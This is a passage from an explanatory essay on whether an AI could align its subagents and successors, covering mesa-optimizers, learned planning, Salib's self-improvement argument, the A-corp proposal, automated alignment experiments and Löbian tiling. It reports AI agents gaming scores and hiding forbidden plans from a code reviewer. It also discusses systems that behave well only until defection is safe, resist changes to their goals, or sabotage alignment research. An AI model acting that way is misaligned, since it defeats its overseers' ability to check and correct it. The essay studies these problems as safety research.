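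Developers can't easily remove this advantage. Penalising networks for long computations makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but if any do arise, the penalty favours those that rely on a stand-in that is quick to compute. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a mesa-optimizer may become competent at pursuing stand-ins before it becomes aligned, if it ever does.

A stand-in may be harmless while conditions stay as they were in training, but they seldom do, and a capable optimizer may find ways to exploit a small change that a weaker one would miss. Demski and Garrabrant add that a mesa-optimizer might realise it is being selected and perform well only until it is safe to stop. Tests protect poorly against this because they measure average performance, and such a subagent could fail only once, when failure would do the most damage. Demski and Garrabrant also use a result from computability theory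 to argue that observation alone cannot establish trust in the worst case.

### Limiting a subagent instead of aligning it

Shah objected that the argument assumes subagents with long-term goals they pursue without limit. A parent system could instead give a subagent limited time, restrict its actions, or allow it to use only normal strategies. For example, when Shah writes a post, he tries to make it good without thinking about how it serves his larger aims, but he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence as much as possible.

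This seems right for designed subagents. The purchasing system could ask a subagent to obtain three quotes for steel by Friday from five named suppliers, and a subagent that really had that goal would have little reason to seize more computing power. Nobody in the discussion answered Shah directly, but Garrabrant's reply about epistemic subsystems contains an answer. A developer might search for a subsystem with a modest goal, such as making its map of the world more accurate than any slightly altered version. On a small scale, a subsystem with the unlimited goal of making the map match the world would behave the same way, so the search might return that one. A parent can write a limit into a request but can't be sure that a network found by search has learned the limit.

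A machine learning practitioner who writes as nostalgebraist made a different objection, that engineers deal with imperfect goals every day. His models can affect the world only through an output channel, and he can put safety restrictions on that channel from outside. One model only chose which of a set of items to show a user. If a superhuman AI replaced it but had the same output channel, he argued, not much could go wrong. He thought this kind of confinement suited subsystems better than whole AIs, because the designer decides what a subsystem's output can influence.

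Manheim replied that the parent can't pass its full objective to a subsystem, so the problem remains whether the subsystem is clever or stupid. That explains why a subsystem may do its job badly, but nostalgebraist's point was about how much harm it could do, which a narrow channel does limit. The better answer is that some jobs can't be done through a narrow channel. A negotiator has to write messages to people, and those messages could contain false promises or threats. Even a system that only chooses what people see can influence them if it does so for long enough. Narrow channels could make many subsystems safe, whether or not anyone planned their goals, but the subsystems with the broadest tasks would still need other protection.

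### Planning that networks have learned

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues knew of no clear example of a mesa-optimizer. Researchers have since found learned planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from its internal activity where it would move and where it would push each box. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

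To test whether these plans drove behaviour, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. When the researchers altered the activity of its last layer to represent the long route, the network solved the level by that route in 98.8 per cent of cases in the first set and 80.6 per cent in the second. Alterations based on random probes succeeded in 27.8 per cent of cases in the first set and 4.1 per cent in the second.

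Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same type in more detail. They found that 59 of its 96 memory channels store planned moves. When they erased what those channels carried over from one step to the next, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. They understood the mechanism well enough to strengthen the connections that extend plans, after which a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

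Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that an agentic mesa-optimizer now exists. They also found a slight mismatch between its values and its training. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values the network stores with its plans don't depend on length. The network still tends to choose shorter routes because its plans grow a few squares at a time and the shorter route usually connects first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. It is debatable whether the network has an explicitly represented objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, since Taufeeque and colleagues say only that its plan activity resembles a value function.

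These results support Demski and Garrabrant's claim that search can produce planners nobody specified. They give less support to the claim that such planners can't be managed, since the researchers read this network's plans and changed them. But the network is small and plays a single puzzle. Its analysts inspected every channel by hand and still couldn't explain 21 of them. A parent system would need to analyse much larger parts, and probably much faster.

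The evidence from language models is more mixed, and most of it concerns rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended its line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features for that word, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which suggests it had chosen the original rhyme before writing the line.

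*What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that model size mattered. It tested whether altering the features for a rhyme also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, those words changed no more than they would through random sampling, but in models with 8 and 14 billion they changed more.

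Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information when it wrote the second line. The others kept drawing on the word they had to rhyme with. The results in *What's the plan?* seem to conflict with this, perhaps because its experiments steered the models by altering their activity, and a model may respond to a strengthened signal that it doesn't normally use.

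A parent system that monitored its subagents could make the same mistake. It might watch what looked like a plan inside a subagent and miss the mechanism that determined what the subagent did. The rhyme experiments also don't show that a language model is a mesa-optimizer, because choosing a rhyme several words ahead is very different from pursuing a goal of one's own.

### Whether subagents can all gain from combining

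A parent system that knew what its subagents wanted would still have to combine them, and the theorems of Lee and colleagues set some limits on this. In their model, a subagent gains from joining a group if the group makes the outcomes it favours more likely. They measure this gain by the average logarithm of the subagent's own probabilities. If the group averages its members' probabilities, it can't make one member better off without making another worse off.

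Combining by multiplication, the rule described earlier, gives better results, but only with three or more outcomes. Suppose two subagents choose between suppliers A and B, and favour A with probabilities of 60 and 80 per cent. Combined with equal weights, they choose A about 71 per cent of the time, so the first gains and the second loses. Now suppose there is a third supplier, C, and one subagent gives A, B and C probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, while the other gives 90, 1 and 9. The combination chooses A about 94 per cent of the time and each of the others about 3 per cent. Both subagents gain, because they agree on their favourite and their disagreements over the alternatives largely cancel out.

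Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of subagents are incompatible, so that at least one loses however much influence the parent system gives each of them. To fix such a group, the parent would have to change the members' goals or replace some of them. But if a combination benefits every member, the parent can change its overall behaviour slightly and still divide it among subagents that all gain.

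Another of their results concerns the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be good in some way can make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. Suppose a parent system gives more weight to a helpful component without reducing the weight of other components that agree with it. Lee and colleagues prove that if the parent's overall behaviour changes little enough, components opposed to the helpful one must gain weight to compensate. They also prove that, for small changes, deliberately bringing out an opposed component and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than reinforcing the good one alone. To use this method, a parent would first have to find such a component, and the components in their mathematical model need not correspond to real mechanisms.

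## Whether an AI could solve, or would avoid, its own alignment problem

Human developers also face most of the problems described so far. A capable AI might be better placed to solve them, since it could copy itself, examine its own workings and test a new part thousands of times. Or it might recognise the danger and decline to create anything powerful enough to turn against it. Theorists have mostly debated these possibilities for successor AIs, and only part of what they say applies to subagents.

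### Why an AI would want its goals to last

A parent system would have its own motive for controlling its parts, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call *goal preservation* in *How to Count AIs*. An AI resists changes to its goals because it foresees that it won't achieve its current goals if it has different ones. They credit the idea to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he listed aims that would serve almost any final goal.

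Suppose the purchasing system's only goal is to buy steel cheaply, and its developers propose an update that would make it value suppliers' profits. The updated system would willingly pay more, but the system evaluates the update by its current goal, and paying more is worse by that goal. The same reasoning gives it a motive to monitor its subagents, because one whose goals have drifted will spend the system's money on something else.

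An AI that wants to preserve a goal may not be able to. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that today's AIs understand their own weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, no better than people understand their own neurons. It expects this to change eventually. AIs may learn to edit their weights, or an AI produced by ordinary training may work out how to build one that is far easier to understand.

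The same piece warns that an AI would fix whatever it regarded as a flaw, even if people valued it. For example, it might replace a drive resembling human curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. An AI with conflicting drives would therefore have to decide which ones to keep before it could align its parts with them. It could do that to its own satisfaction and end up further from what its makers intended.

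### What an AI could do that people can't

An AI's clearest advantage over a human employer is that it can delegate to a copy of itself. An exact copy starts out with the original's tendencies, even if neither could describe them, so the AI avoids some of the difficulty of specifying a goal. But the copy is no more capable than the original, and the two will begin to differ as they receive different instructions and information.

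A parent system with access to its subagents' weights could also save a working version of a negotiator, change one thing, and run both versions through the same 1,000 negotiations. If the new version did worse, the parent could restore the old one. This would catch faults that show up in tests, but it would miss a subagent that behaves well only while it believes it is being tested.

An AI could also apply far more labour to the problem than people can. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a hypothetical 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years of work in a year. The essay adds that AIs about as capable as people wouldn't need to align a superintelligence straight away, and that their problem would at first be quite similar to the one people face now.

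Finally, an AI could choose parts that are easy to check. The purchasing system might use a trained network to find suppliers but a short program to release payments. Human engineers can do this too, so it gives the AI an advantage only if it finds understandable designs for jobs where people have found none.

### Salib's argument for holding back

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that these advantages matter much. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the standard argument that a more capable AI would endanger people. That argument has three premises: alignment is hard, a system can combine any level of capability with any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*), and almost any goal gives a capable system reason to seek resources, power and its own survival (*instrumental convergence*). None of these premises depends on who builds the more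 capable AI, so if they give people a reason to fear it, they give other AIs the same reason. Salib says readers can take words like "fear" as metaphors, since his argument requires only that AIs act as if they had such states.

He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful system to collect steel for it. The new system starts dismantling the hardware its creator runs on, and destroys the creator when it tries to interfere.

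The AI might hope to avoid this by giving the new system the same goal it has. However, if its training rewarded it only for the clips it made itself, a copy of that reward would produce a rival that wants to make all the clips. The AI could instead give both systems a single shared reward, so that success for one counts as success for the other. Salib thinks this fails because of *goal misgeneralization*, as when an agent trained to find doors learned to seek red things instead. An AI rewarded in training for making paper clips may have come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same reward, may discover that casting is faster and come to value that. The successor would then make more clips, but without the bending that the original values.

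Researchers have observed this kind of mistake. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

An AI can copy its reward function because that is readable code. But the goals it learned are spread across billions of parameters, and it would have to interpret them before it could pass them on through training. Interpretation is also one of the main obstacles for people trying to align AI, so Salib concludes that aligning a more capable AI is about as hard for an AI as for people.

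### The order in which abilities appear

According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, see the risk in doing so, and align the improved version. He rates the six possible orders by how dangerous they would be to people.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
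| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects easier abilities to appear first, and he thinks the easiest is seeing the risk of self-improvement. This requires an AI to know that it has goals and that an improved system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement also requires expertise in machine learning. He puts alignment last because aligned systems are rare among capable ones, so anyone looking for one will probably find many ways to build unaligned ones first. Human experience fits this ranking, since most people can follow the argument about AI risk, few can advance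 the technology, and nobody has solved alignment.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. Even if one of the dangerous orders were likely, he thinks the reason would usually be reassuring. For example, we could expect AIs to solve alignment before self-improvement only if alignment were the easier problem, and then people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve it soon. The exception is an AI that improves itself before it recognizes the risk. In a shorter version of the paper, he suggests that a narrow system might improve itself the way a chess engine plays chess, with no awareness of its situation, which he calls extremely dangerous.

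*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* goes further, arguing that an unaligned AI could not rapidly improve itself unless it could solve alignment, because no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals. This claim is too strong, since a rational agent sometimes takes a large risk to avoid a larger one. Suppose an AI gives itself a 5 per cent chance of achieving its goal before its developers replace it. A successor would have a 90 per cent chance of achieving whatever it wanted, but only a 20 per cent chance of wanting the same thing. Building the successor would raise the chance of achieving the original AI's goal from 5 to 18 per cent. Salib's argument works best for an AI that is unlikely to be replaced and has no urgent need to achieve its goal.

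It also treats alignment as either solved or unsolved. An AI that could fairly reliably align slightly stronger systems, but not far stronger ones, doesn't fit neatly into any of the six orders. Such an AI might proceed by small steps, as *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests.

### Safer ways to improve

Readers of the shorter version pointed out that an AI could become more capable without building a new mind. One said that if he were an upload, a human mind running on a computer, he would be comfortable with faster processors and more memory, and might add a calculator or a search engine before changing his core algorithms. Another suggested that an AI could gain better knowledge of the world, make more copies of itself, or use many narrow AIs that act like fingers.

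Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky, and suggested that his argument covers improvements that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in an AI's goals. He added that the safer kinds seem less likely to transform what an AI can do. He also cited Bostrom's point that a large increase in speed can change priorities, since a human mind running thousands of times faster would find the ordinary world almost motionless and choose different ways of solving problems. That may be true of extreme cases, but it gives an AI little reason to refuse a modest upgrade. Salib's reply narrows his claim to one about radical changes, which AIs would hesitate to make.

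Copies are a harder case. Salib thinks an AI's learned goals will usually refer to itself, because training rewards a system only for its own actions. An AI whose goal is to be the one bending metal gains nothing when a copy does it. A reader proposed that the AI delete each copy after a short time or a single task, and forbid copies from making further copies. This would limit how far they could drift, and the reader thought an AI facing competition or the threat of shutdown would accept the remaining risk.

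Salib also worries that large groups of agents often behave in ways their members don't intend, as corporations and governments do. There is some evidence for this in AI. Anthropic's *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports that teams of AI agents working toward a common goal found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. So a parent that trusts each copy still has to check what they do together.

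Another possible reply is that an AI could pass on a simple goal more easily than people can pass on their complicated values. This is true if the AI can write the goal directly into a program that acts on it, but much less true if the recipient learns its goal in training. In Salib's example, two generations of AI misread "make paper clips", which is about as simple as a goal can be.

None of this will matter much if people decide whether to build more capable AI. Salib accepts that developers could push AI beyond human ability whatever the AIs prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models now help develop their successors. Salib speculates that AIs might cooperate to stop such research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results. That could delay a more dangerous system, but developers would already have lost control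 of the AIs that sabotaged their research.

### What carries over to subagents

Salib's argument is weaker for subagents because it rests on the danger of an AI creating something more capable than itself. A copy is only as capable as its parent, and a narrow tool is less capable. Subagents can still do harm through their numbers or by misusing access the parent gave them, but the parent doesn't start out less intelligent than they are.

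The parent also controls whether changes to a subagent are undone. One reader suggested that an AI could improve itself gradually, keep backups, and undo any change that altered its values. Salib answered that the altered AI would want to keep its new values and so wouldn't restore the old version. That is a good answer when an AI modifies itself. But if a parent modifies a negotiating subagent, the parent holds the backup and decides whether to use it, and the parent's own goals haven't changed.

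Designed subagents also tend to need only simple goals, such as obtaining three quotes, which are easier to pass on than the parent's full set of goals.

In another respect, subagents are harder to avoid than successors. An AI that refuses to build a successor can carry on as it is, but one that refuses to delegate must do all the work itself. It also can't refuse to create unplanned subagents it doesn't know about. It can only avoid the powerful searches most likely to produce them, and would lose whatever those searches might have found. Developers can overrule its caution here too, since a company that bought the purchasing system to run 1,000 negotiations at once won't accept one at a time.

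### Employing subagents that want something else

A parent might be able to use subagents that don't share its goals, as companies use employees who don't share theirs. *How to Count AIs*, which Salib co-wrote two years after his paper on self-improvement, develops a version of this idea. It proposes a new legal entity called an *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, which people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

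An A-corp's master key is a secret code that proves authority to act for the corporation. Whoever holds it can do anything the law allows the corporation to do. The holder can also issue tokens with narrower powers, and can revoke them or let them expire. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. One copy's token lets it inspect the network settings but not change them, while another's lets it authorise purchases of up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check that a requested action falls within the token's scope, without needing to know the identity or goals of the AI making the request.

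How much power the key holder shares would depend on how far it trusts the recipient. An AI could safely share its key with an exact copy if it wants all its copies jointly to help users, but not if it wants to be the helper itself, because each copy would then try to take over the corporation's resources. Agents whose goals partly overlap might share limited powers. For example, a copy instructed to book a flight to Istanbul might let another copy, instructed to book one to Copenhagen, research cars to the airport, and extend that copy's powers as trust grew.

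Even a badly misaligned subagent could be useful under this arrangement. The A-corp would give it narrow permissions and, in return for its work, let it use a small share of the corporation's resources for its own purposes. The subagent would accept because agents need resources, above all computing power, and it could not legally own any. The key holder would have good reason to be careful, because the law would treat anything done with a valid token as the corporation's own act, and the corporation could lose everything it owned because of a subagent's crime.

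The proposed scheme's success would depend on how much a subagent could gain by behaving honestly compared with misusing its permissions. Suppose it receives one hour of computing a day for its own projects but could seize 1,000 hours. It would gain as much from honesty only if it expected to keep its job for nearly three years, and many subagents run for minutes. The parent would therefore need to keep what a subagent could seize small compared with what it could earn. It would also need limits on the group as a whole, because 1,000 subagents that may each spend $100 without asking can together spend $100,000.

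Arbel and colleagues expect the key holder to make mistakes, and they rely on selection to correct those mistakes. They argue that a corporation that gives broad powers to an agent with rival goals will waste its resources and run out of computing power, so the corporations that survive will be those whose parts work together. This is almost the reverse of Landry and Ellen's account, in which selection among the parts breaks up the whole. Both kinds of selection could operate at once, as they do among animals and among the cells inside them. But selection among corporations favours those that keep their resources, and a corporation could keep its resources while pursuing a goal its owners never chose.

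### An experiment in which AI aligns AI

For a long time, the dispute over whether an AI could align other AIs was almost entirely theoretical. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an early experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed human researchers.

In August 2026, a larger test followed in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in other models, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Most of the models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their findings on a forum. Each agent proposed a training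 method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, if a model's honesty score rose from 40 to 85 out of 100, the method closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also barred the agents from having the model imitate Claude or any stronger model, so that improvements had to come from the method itself.

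The agents improved the models on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. The leading methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for several different tests seems to have been essential, because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for only one.

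For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea that preserved the model's other abilities scored above zero. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while methods from six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The experiment is better evidence that agents can search many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that they have better ideas.

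In the trial most relevant to successors, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally provides. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. However, the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, and the trial measured only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to repair.

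These results count against the view that an AI can do nothing useful until it has solved alignment completely. They don't refute Salib's argument, in which an AI has to pass on goals it may not be able to identify. The agents in the experiment were trying to do well on behavioural tests that people had chosen. A parent system could use the same approach to reduce dishonesty in a negotiator if it had several good tests for dishonesty, but it still wouldn't know what goals the negotiator had learned.

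The agents also needed supervision. A monitor, again running on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In ten, agents built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that approved their code. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden tests, and the scoring program rejected any method the reviewer hadn't approved, so the experimenters were relying on permissions, much as Arbel and colleagues recommend. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not do so.

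Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents have no test to optimize against when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written one. Some faults may appear only after a system has worked for days, and an agent that can try hundreds of half-hour repairs could try far fewer repairs for these faults. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

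## Trusting a subagent without predicting its actions

A parent system can test and repair its subagents, but only in situations that it thinks to test. Some theorists think it could also have good reason to trust a subagent in new situations without predicting what the subagent will do there.

### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

The usual example is chess. A person playing Stockfish 17, a program much stronger than any human, can't predict its moves, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. But they can easily predict that Stockfish will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is aiming for.

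These two beliefs are compatible, even though the moves determine the result, because nobody, including Stockfish, can work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. A surprising move by a stronger player is evidence that the onlooker has missed something in the position.

In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky (2016) takes the same example from the programmers' side. Before the chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, its programmers didn't know what moves it would make or how he would reply. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win and do so effectively. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one can't predict. An agent can also apply it to itself. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute doesn't know what it will think, but expects the thinking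 to help it win.

An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) calls this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky gives the corresponding rule for mathematical work, which is to mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, expressions such as "every" and "some". For example, a parent system may rely on the statement that every payment a negotiator makes will go to an approved account, but not on the statement that the negotiator will pay a certain supplier on Tuesday.

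Deep Blue's programmers had written its search and knew what it counted as a win. A parent system may lack this knowledge of its subagent. If the programmers had accidentally made Deep Blue try to lose, its skill would have made the result worse. This sort of trust therefore suits a designed subagent whose goal and way of choosing actions are known. With a mesa-optimizer, whose goal nobody chose, the parent would first have to discover both.

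### The Löbian obstacle

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Trust is always relative to a particular set of possible modifications. A design *tiles* if agents built to it approve of successors with the same safety-relevant features, so that these features persist from one agent to the next.

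Early work on tiling used agents that act on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered such agents the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the most natural design of this kind has a problem.

Suppose the purchasing system reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. The difficulty arises as follows:

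1. The purchasing system takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
2. It wants to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that whenever the successor takes an action, T contains a proof that the action is safe.
4. To approve the successor, it has to prove that the successor's actions really are safe.
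5. It therefore needs a general principle: for every action, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent system can't have such a principle. If □P stands for "T proves P", and ⊢ means "proves", his theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If T proved the purchasing system's principle for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including paying the whole steel budget to a stranger. T can presumably also prove that this payment is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent.

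The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Proofs in T can be checked within T, so T also proves that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the assumption that provable P implies P, P is true. This whole argument can be carried out in T, and its conclusion, "if L is provable, then P", is L itself. So T proves L, and therefore P.

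*Tiling Agents*, a wiki entry on the subject, calls an agent's inability to form this kind of trust in its successors the *Löbian obstacle*. The obstacle arises even if every proof in T is correct, because the purchasing system can't establish this from inside T. But it applies only to blanket approval. Once the successor has found a proof that a particular payment is safe, its predecessor can read the proof and accept the conclusion. The predecessor can't certify in advance all the proofs it hasn't seen, which it would need to do if it were about to shut down for good.

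### Proof systems that run down

One workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. If T₀ is the basic system, T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because the missing step is an axiom of T₁. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, since the principle added to T₁ applies only to what T₀ proves, not to everything T₁ proves.

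An agent that starts with T₁₀ can hand over to a successor only ten times, because the last successor uses T₀ and can't approve another like itself. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though each is supposed to be an improvement.

How soon this matters depends on the number of handovers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that people exaggerate how many an AI would need. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, so he thinks in terms of tens of changes rather than billions. On that estimate, an agent that began with T₁₀₀ might never run out of levels. But if an agent has to approve its own further thinking in the same way, as Yudkowsky's chess player does, and uses up one level per minute of thought, 100 levels would last less than two hours.

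### Asking for a proof later

In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) found a way for an agent to approve an exact copy of itself without weakening its proof system. He used a toy problem in which a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program should say yes to the chocolate, accept a broad range of successors, and make sure every later successor takes the chocolate too.

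In Payor's first version, a program is good if every possible chain of successors starting from it takes the chocolate, and the program accepts any successor that it can prove good. It can't accept itself, because it would have to prove that every program it can prove good really is good, including programs that refuse chocolate. For a program that refuses chocolate, this means proving that T will never prove the false statement that the program is good. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent.

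His second version redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only *provably* good successors. The program still accepts any successor it can prove good. To approve itself, it only has to show that any successor it can prove good is provably good. This is trivially true, so the program accepts its own copy.

The program avoids the forbidden principle because it proves only that each later successor will come with a proof, not that those proofs will be right. To conclude that the chocolate actually gets taken all along the chain, we have to assume that whatever T proves is true. People can assume this from outside, but the program can't derive it. Payor also found that his program rejects a harmless variant that searches for a proof that a proof exists. He calls the method brittle and says it isn't new, since a commenter named Giles had proposed it 13 years earlier.

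Even so, the change suggests a more practical arrangement, in which each decision is justified when it arises. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something similar for programs that inspect and modify themselves. She would require a proof for each modification, and she thinks progress in software verification and large language models makes this worth revisiting.

### Probability in place of proof

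A reader of Payor's post asked whether it would help to accept successors that are almost certain to be good. Each version could have a small chance of failing, provided the chances shrink fast enough to keep the total risk low. If every handover carries a 1 per cent risk of failure, the chance that 100 handovers all succeed is about 37 per cent. If the first carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many handovers there are.

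The architecture in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also limits total risk. It accepts a change only if the change passes a statistical test, and it counts each approval against a fixed error budget. It freezes the base model and lets the agent alter only a small adapter and the surrounding software. The test can therefore only select among behaviours that the base model already produces, which makes the system safer but limits how far it can improve.

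Payor replied to the reader by asking why anyone should trust the probabilities. The best answer he knew of was *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones it hasn't yet settled, and revises those probabilities as it computes. By definition, no bettor with limited computing power can make money from it indefinitely without risking large losses.

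Logical inductors have a form of self-trust. Suppose one hasn't finished adding up the amounts in a long contract. If it is told that it will later give an 80 per cent probability to the total exceeding $1 million, its present probability will also tend toward 80 per cent. It treats its later probabilities as better informed than its present ones, but it doesn't assume that everything it comes to believe is true. That assumption would bring back Löb's problem.

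Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, so there is no obvious barrier to this approach. But a logical inductor's guarantee holds only in the limit. It may make any finite number of mistakes first, and its early beliefs can be almost anything. A purchasing system couldn't tell from this guarantee whether its beliefs deserved trust yet. Trusting a future self's beliefs also doesn't guarantee that it will act on the same goals.

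### A theorem about updateless agents

Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face.

In one example, a being called Omega, which can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. A policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse to pay once it has seen heads, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself.

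In one version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because the single calculation leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. A real agent also couldn't work out all its responses in advance.

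UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. For each observation o, it takes the action a that maximises

E(u | my response to o is a)

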